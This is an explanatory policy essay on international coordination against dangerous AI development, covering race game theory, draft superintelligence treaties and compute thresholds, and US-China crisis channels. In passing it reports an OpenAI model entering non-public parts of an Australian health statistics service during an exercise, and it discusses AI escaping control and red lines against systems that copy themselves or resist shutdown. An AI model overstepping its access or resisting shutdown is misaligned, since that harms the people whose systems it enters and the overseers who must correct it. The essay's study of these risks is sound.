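# Tools for international coordination on dangerous AI development, and why high-leverage ways to improve them are hard to find

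## What coordination on a dangerous technology requires

Tools for international coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) are arrangements through which separate states and companies restrain or align what they do with the technology. They range from a telephone line between two capitals to a treaty with inspectors. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the harms people fear from it would cross borders. Among these harms, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, name systems that escape human control, non-experts who use AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that leads to conflict.

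Many of the people building these systems say they would prefer a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up. Rival chief executives voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort on the necessary tools (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). But a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race ahead, because it has to act on a guess about what the others will do.

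### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) applied both to rival states. Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, derive both from a single model of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most important tasks.

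In the model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that does less to reduce risk. The country that reaches the technology first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added danger.

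In this illustrative example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of 10 or 2, so it expects 6. If one accelerates alone, it expects 8 and its rival expects 4, before subtracting a shared cost of 1. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff.

| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
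| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by accelerating, whatever Country 2 does. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. This happens even if neither country misunderstands the other. Proof that its rival will hold back doesn't give a country a reason to do the same, because it would still get 7 by accelerating and only 6 by holding back.

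Raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost of 3 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who eat best if they trap a stag together but lose it if one of them chases a rabbit. Each country now does best under mutual restraint, which gives it 6, compared with 5 for accelerating alone. But a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 1, so it will accelerate if it expects its rival to, which makes mutual racing stable as well as mutual restraint.

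The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two motives for defecting. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and "fear" is the loss it avoids by defecting against someone who defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 1 and fear is 2. In the assurance game, greed falls to minus 1 but fear is still 2, so fear alone can make an agreement fail even when everyone wants it.

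With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back when it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is two thirds in the second table, and it would fall to two fifths if the shared cost rose to 5. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more generally that the wider the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, the less certainty each side needs. It concludes that verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, can be far from perfect and still work, which follows if both sides are playing an assurance game. Two thirds is still a lot of trust to expect between rivals, and the arithmetic assumes that both governments see the same danger. If one puts the shared cost at 1 and the other at 3, the first will accelerate whatever its rival does, the second will know this, and both will race.

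A prisoner's dilemma needs rewards or penalties. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 on any country that accelerates removes the gain from accelerating while the rival holds back, which leaves an assurance game. A penalty of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A reward of the same size for holding back has the same effect. Either way, somebody has to detect acceleration. If only half the offenders are caught, a penalty of 1.5 deters only as much as a certain penalty of 0.75, which is too little. In an assurance game, information is mostly enough on its own, because a country that can see its rival holding back has no reason to accelerate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which supplies information about compliance, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs.

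Jervis notes that when the same players expect to face a prisoner's dilemma together indefinitely, defecting is no longer the only rational choice, because a player who cheats can lose the other's cooperation later. Abraham and colleagues caution that this lesson applies imperfectly to AI, where a decisive breakthrough might end the repeated interaction.

Researchers dispute which of the two games describes AI. In models of AI races, including the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the answer depends heavily on how bad the players think a disaster would be. It also depends on which options officials write down. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be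 no better off. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

### What the tools do

Jervis identifies three things that make cooperation more likely: better outcomes from cooperating, worse outcomes from defecting, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. The first includes limiting what a state loses if it cooperates and the other side cheats. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, which is why opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the American margin of safety was large enough to let Russia get ahead for a while. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies much the same conditions for private AI companies: high trust, large shared gains, small losses from being let down, small gains from cheating,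 and heavy shared losses if everyone cheats.

Coordination tools act on these conditions in five ways: they establish facts, set rules, check compliance, reward or punish, and manage crises. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, instead uses seven models, including joint research and the distribution of benefits. Joint research mostly establishes facts, and sharing benefits rewards participation, so the shorter list omits little.

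| Tool | What it is | Jobs it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts from many countries who assess the evidence | Establish facts |
| AI safety institute | A government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks | Establish facts; check compliance, if a rule exists and developers give access |
| Confidence-building measure | A modest step, such as notification or a visit, that lowers suspicion without limiting capabilities | Establish facts about what a rival is doing |
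| Incident channel | An agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks | Manage a crisis; establish facts |
| Framework convention | A treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves specific limits to later protocols | Set a rule, in stages |
| Binding treaty | A written agreement that creates legal duties between states | Set a rule; check and punish only if the text provides for it |
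| Inspectorate | A body with rights of access to sites or records | Check compliance |
| Sanctions, export controls, shared benefits | Costs for those who break a rule, or gains for those who keep it | Reward or punish |
| Agreement drafted in advance | A text that governments hold ready for an emergency | Set a rule quickly; manage a crisis |

Few of these tools are much use alone. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the nuclear body's agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

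People can also easily misdiagnose which part of coordination is missing. In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, including images of minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, several other governments opened or widened investigations, and xAI blocked such images only where they were illegal. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* blames missing diplomatic channels and proposes that national institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. But regulators in the major jurisdictions had learned of the problem and responded within days. They lacked a common rule and the means to enforce it abroad, so the proposal's minimum duty to respond is more useful than its data exchange.

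The form of an institution should fit the problem as well. *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (Martin, 1992) argues that multilateral organisation can be efficient when states mainly need to settle on a common course, but is poorly suited to "collaboration" problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. A large forum may therefore help states agree on testing standards but do little to stop one that is determined to race.

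### Leverage, and not knowing the sign

Someone with a limited budget or a limited stock of political favours needs to know which tool to work on. Leverage is the expected reduction in risk that a given amount of money, effort or political capital buys. It is the product of three quantities:

leverage = risk at stake × share of that risk the measure would remove × change in the measure's chance of adoption that the effort causes

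Because the terms are multiplied, a very small value for any one of them greatly reduces the product. A campaigner who cannot change a treaty's chances of adoption has little leverage through it, even if the treaty would remove most of a grave risk. Pushing for a hotline that two governments were about to install anyway also achieves little, because the last term counts only the difference the effort makes. Much advocacy focuses on the size of the risk, which does not help in choosing between measures because it is the same for every measure aimed at that risk.

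The middle term can also be negative. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether achieving a goal would make the outcome better or worse, and in this field it affects even measures that sound harmless, such as openness about progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is a reason to favor disclosure. But Roussel and colleagues report that in an early race model by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because the competitors skimp on safety. Both results can be right under their own assumptions, so a person deciding whether to fund a transparency scheme has to judge which assumptions hold.

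Deterrence raises a more severe version of the same difficulty. Some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could allow more time for safety work but also lead to military escalation, and they decline to say which effect would be larger.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

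Proposals for AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. According to Just Security, OpenAI head Sam Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world urgently needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how coordination on AI differs from nuclear arms control.

Private companies build frontier AI, so an agreement between governments restrains developers only if each government can also direct its own firms. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally relocate easily. Companies also hold systems internally before releasing them, so their public products are a poor guide to what they have.

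A trained model is software, so limiting who may train a powerful one does not prevent others from stealing a copy. Unlike the theft of enriched uranium, copying a model leaves the owner with the original. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

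Civilian uses of AI complicate inspection because hospitals, banks and armies can all run the same general-purpose system. Katzke and Futerman therefore think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a narrow agreement on the largest frontier projects, which they expect to stand out from ordinary commercial work. But inspecting even those projects thoroughly enough to prove compliance may reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

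The technology also changes quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call frontier AI "a moving target" because better algorithms and hardware let developers reach a given capability with fewer resources. A threshold that captures every dangerous project in one year may miss some a few years later, so an AI agreement needs a way to revise its limits.

AI development is easier to control because it depends on specialised chips. Frontier developers need large amounts of compute, meaning these chips and the calculations they perform to train and run AI systems. A few governments can apply export controls at chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and the clusters that house the chips are large and relatively easy to monitor. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and many verification proposals rely on them. This advantage may not last, because inspectors will have less to look for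 if developers learn to spread training across many small sites or to use less compute.

### Five strategies

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. One strategy is to seek a binding treaty that limits AI development, with inspection and penalties strong enough to work in a prisoner's dilemma. A second is to share information and open channels for communicating about incidents, which requires less of governments and is better suited to cases where fear is the main obstacle. A third is to build institutions gradually, starting with common testing methods and moving towards firmer obligations. A fourth is to draft agreements now and wait for a policy window, a short period, often after a shock, when a previously blocked measure can pass. The last is to act without a global agreement, through domestic law, controls on chips, or understandings among companies and allies.

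They disagree on four questions. Do international agreements change what states do, or mostly record what they would have done anyway, and do small agreements grow into larger ones? Can inspectors check compliance without exposing secrets? Would the United States and China accept any limits? How much could any one effort change the answer?

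## The case for a binding treaty that limits AI development

People who want a binding treaty are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one developer anywhere builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, everyone will suffer, including the countries that held back from building it. Voluntary testing and company promises may make ordinary accidents rarer, but they don't restrain a developer who declines to take part.

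Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a nuclear weapon is a tool people decide to use, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. The essay recounts how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, and how the US government responded with voluntary reviews and then export controls. It calls an international prohibition the only solution because neither measure stops a company from building something it cannot control.

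The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, a risk no government would accept from a nuclear plant. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another developer would reach the current frontier in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but no one else did.

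The argument depends heavily on that 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will not want to accept the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues acknowledge, which include lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead and a risk that secrets leak through inspections. But they point out that a halt would also slow job losses and the misuse of AI, so people could support it without sharing MIRI's fear of an AI takeover.

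### What the draft agreement would do

The United States and China would sign first, because they lead in AI by a wide margin. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence, access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in nearly everyone else. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic position is delicate. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

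The central limits apply to training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. They are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. A separate limit on chips uses Nvidia's H100 as the unit.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model ("post-training") | More than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
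| Medium-sized training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it and can pause it |
| Small training | Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

People could keep using models built before the agreement, including those that exceed its limits. Regulators could also exempt work they consider safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

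Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Owners could keep their chips as long as inspectors could check how the chips were used. Otherwise, the chips would have to stay switched off. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

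Because algorithms keep improving, the agreement also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training runs across unmonitored sites, and designing more efficient AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision. States would have to ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

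Two bodies would run the system. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would track chips, review training runs and update the thresholds. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

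A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against members or non-members. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Non-members would also generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. Other states could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

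Nobody expects governments to sign all this at once, and Scher and colleagues sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The United States and China declare that they will not be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
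3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages include much of what supporters of information sharing want. Supporters of a treaty see these stages as preparation and believe the decisive risk remains until stage four.

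### Two designs that ask for less

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find a reason to stop it. Any model above a compute threshold would need audits during its development. Inspectors could examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an AI safety institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the project. The proposal leaves the threshold for the institutes to set. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

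A conditional treaty avoids banning models that turn out to be harmless, which makes it much easier to win support for. But it relies on tests that do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Under their text, institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and states should pause a model if institutes determine that it does. With today's tests, institutes could make neither finding for many models, and negotiators would have to settle what happens to them. China would also have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, since national security rules may keep foreign auditors out.

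*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) instead proposes that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand, and halt development later if they decide they need to. The attraction is that states could build the switch without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that doubts the risk of losing control might still want to be able to shut down a terrorist's project.

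The authors compare an off switch followed by a halt with three alternatives: a US government race for dominance, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other. They rate the off switch and halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. They rate the US race as high-risk for loss of control and war, and light regulation as high-risk for loss of control and misuse. These ratings are the authors' own judgements and depend on the halt happening. Building the switch would not prevent these harms unless countries used it, and it already requires much of the chip tracking that makes the full agreement hard to accept.

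### One training run against every threshold

The proposed limits are far apart. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 H100s. Under the fairly optimistic assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster performs about 10¹⁸. It would reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

Scholefield and colleagues list several other thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed one of the lowest, for a UN treaty. The European Union's AI Act and a since-revoked Biden administration executive order set much higher ones.

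| Threshold | FLOP | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | 17 minutes | International regulation |
| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10²² | 3 hours | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft agreement, post-training | 10²³ | 28 hours | Ban on further training of a finished model |
| Draft agreement, new models | 10²⁴ | 12 days | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 4 months | Classed as posing "systemic risk" |
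| Biden executive order | 10²⁶ | Just over 3 years | Report to the government |
| Conditional treaty | Not set | Unknown | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

If the run used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, it would take just under seven weeks. The draft agreement would ban it because it would use four times the permitted compute. It would fall below both the EU and American thresholds. Whether the conditional treaty would cover it depends on a threshold that nobody has chosen yet.

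The draft's limit is therefore well below the frontier. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, and it acknowledges that even 10²⁴ is a gamble. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers find out what a model can do only after training it.

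### Thresholds go stale

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster of 16 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could do the work of 1,000 in a little under four years. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that for developers catching up with existing capabilities, the computation needed may fall by a factor of 60 a year. If so, 16 chips would match 1,000 in about a year.

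MIRI has nevertheless kept the same limits, which its *Summary* (2026) repeated in May. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings in July and still described it as technically sufficient "if implemented today". The original limits left some room for progress because MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. But every year that passes uses up some of that room, so keeping the same numbers effectively loosens the limits.

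Supporters reply that the technical body could lower the thresholds and that the research ban would slow the progress that makes them outdated. Inspectors would also approve only training methods on an official list, so a company could not openly use an illegal discovery. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the compute limits depend on the research ban, which is much harder to check. Chips are easier to detect because they are large, expensive and hot, whereas a new algorithm may need only a few people and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede.

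Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that limits on training would become less effective if developers could make models more capable by increasing inference, the computation a model uses when it answers questions. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this against benchmark data. It found that the gains from more inference level off, and that models with more training do better at any given amount of inference. It estimates that a model with a tenth of the training needs roughly 25 times as much inference to perform as well, though its figures for one science benchmark (1.6 million tokens of text against 111,300) work out closer to 14 times. Either way, inference is an inefficient substitute for training, so limits on training would still have some effect.

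Ruiloba Portilla is less reassuring about a second route, in which developers have a model reason at length to produce high-quality examples, then train a better model on them. The cost of running one standard set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, so such examples are quickly becoming cheap to produce. The data cannot show whether companies are already repeating this process to produce steadily better models.

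The treaty's permission to keep using existing models is also out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once systems could do this, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, with far more intrusive monitoring. The Mythos episode shows how much capabilities grew within months of that judgement. A treaty signed now would probably need rules on use that the draft does not contain.

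### Would a pause favour cheaters?

If honest countries stop under the treaty and a dishonest one carries on in secret, the least trustworthy developer gains the lead. In the draft, Scher and colleagues say inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of training compute in 12 days. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1 per cent of the lower figure would be enough for that training run.

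However, a short illegal run would gain the cheater little, because the limit is well below the frontier and the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. To overtake everyone else, a cheater would need either a much larger cluster, which is easier to find, or much better algorithms, so the strength of this objection also depends on the research ban. Scher and colleagues add whistleblower protections, including asylum, because even a secret project needs staff, and some may be frightened of what they are building. All of this checking is subject to the transparency–security trade-off.

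A stricter treaty could require countries to destroy the chips, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI, but their choice means a country could break out of the agreement quickly.

The draft has a more basic weakness in its voting rules. Surprise inspections and findings of a violation both require consensus in the Executive Council. As long as the Council consists of the United States and China, each can block inspections of its own sites and findings against itself. The rules therefore work best against third countries. Between the two countries that matter most, the treaty depends on each side's own intelligence agencies and on what each is willing to do alone.

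### Would enforcement lead to war?

Under the draft treaty, a country acting alone could use military force. The draft lets a state take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the Council reviews each action for compliance. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Together, these clauses could make an unauthorised training run the size of DeepSeek's R1 grounds for sabotage or even an air strike, if sanctions and diplomacy had failed.

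Scher and colleagues answer that states already attack projects they consider a mortal threat, with or without a treaty. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Written rules might make such attacks rarer and smaller. Under the draft treaty, an attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not occupy territory or overthrow a government. The draft also forbids other members from retaliating against an attack that follows these rules.

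Iraq and Iran are limited precedents because neither had nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, so a strike on a data centre in either country could lead to nuclear retaliation. A promise not to retaliate binds only countries that have signed and still feel bound. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage threats and low under their preferred halt. But the halt they later drafted with colleagues keeps sabotage as a last resort. The lower rating is justified only if inspections settle most suspicions before anyone considers force, and the mutual veto makes that less likely in the most dangerous case.

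### Who would control the controllers?

A body that can find every large group of chips, approve training runs and question scientists could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. Narrow legal powers and transparency could limit the body's misuse of its power.

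The comparison favours a treaty less than it seems to, because it assumes that somebody succeeds in controlling a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely on the present path. Ordinary AI could still concentrate power before then, so the comparison is partly right, but the danger of a treaty body does not depend on any such breakthrough. Of the four risks that Barnett and Scher assess under an off switch and halt, they rate lasting authoritarian rule as medium and the other three as low.

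The draft divides some power. Countries do much of their own intelligence gathering, the technical body's director-general serves four-year terms that the Council can cut short, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. These checks mainly protect the United States and China from each other. Other members can recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them, and the text gives no other member a vote. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its advanced AI hardware. The agreement has no end date, and because changes need consensus, either founding member could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to resume development.

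More founding members would help smaller states but slow consensus, and Scher and colleagues kept the Council small for speed. The conditional treaty concentrates less power, because national institutes make the judgements and governments enforce them, but this also gives each government more room to be lenient with its own companies. Any treaty strong enough to stop a superpower will also frighten everyone else, so the choice depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. A powerful and imperfect authority may be worth having if the probability is 10 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent the authority itself could easily be the larger risk.

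### Public calls for a ban

Support for a prohibition now extends far beyond AI researchers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories who agree on little else, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Such a broad coalition would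 be harder to hold together around a longer text that specified thresholds, inspectors and penalties.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March, with support from groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration calls for a halt to the superintelligence race on the same two conditions. It also sets red lines, which are systems that no developer may build, such as those that copy themselves or resist being switched off.

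National leaders have asked for less. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders want mandatory safety tests before release and ask UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The leaders did not ask for a ban or define the thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among those who endorsed the call.

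Two days later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' call but said the urgency required practical solutions. The leaders' capability thresholds raise the problem that led MIRI to count computation instead, because a meeting called after a model crossed a threshold would be about a system that already exists.

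## The case for sharing information and opening crisis channels

Rivals who refuse to limit themselves may still want to avoid accidents and misunderstandings about attacks. People who favor starting with information argue that it is the easiest thing for the two sides to exchange, because a treaty requires a government to give up something it wants, while a warning requires only sending a message and perhaps accepting some embarrassment.

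The accidents they worry about have started to happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have more. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) entered sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate.

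### Hotlines and rules at sea

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The link used teleprinters because written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of mishearing. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so either side would soon notice if the other stopped answering.

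The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby might have seen the planes but couldn't have told why they were there. An AI incident channel would similarly let governments explain actions whose purpose others can't observe.

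The hotline left leaders free to decide what to report. A 1971 agreement required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the behaviour that made emergency messages necessary. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the USS Walker, had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, ships that shadowed the other navy had to keep a safe distance, and commanders could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Crews used agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. The two navies also met every year to review recent incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had disrupted most other contacts. The agreement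 didn't limit the size of either fleet, which is partly why both navies could accept it. American officials credited it with reducing dangerous encounters, although both navies had other reasons to be careful.

### Calls that nobody answered

American experience with China has been worse. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, saying the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

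Analysts usually offer two explanations. Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the Communist Party leadership has decided on a position. Beijing may also think that a reliable crisis line would make American forces bolder near its coast. Better equipment would not solve either problem.

Military contact has since recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that naval and air officers discussed unsafe encounters in Shanghai later that month. In September the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and this time the delay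 came at least partly from disagreement within the American administration.

### The agreement of September 2026

The AI channel began separately, in trade talks. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China gave no date, and the United States had not announced the dialogue when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* soon afterwards.

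The United States made its proposal on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to a team led by Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reported. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. That probably made agreement easier, since a warning system doesn't require either side to give ground on chips. China's commerce ministry counts an exchange on AI's risks and benefits during that week's trade consultations as the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

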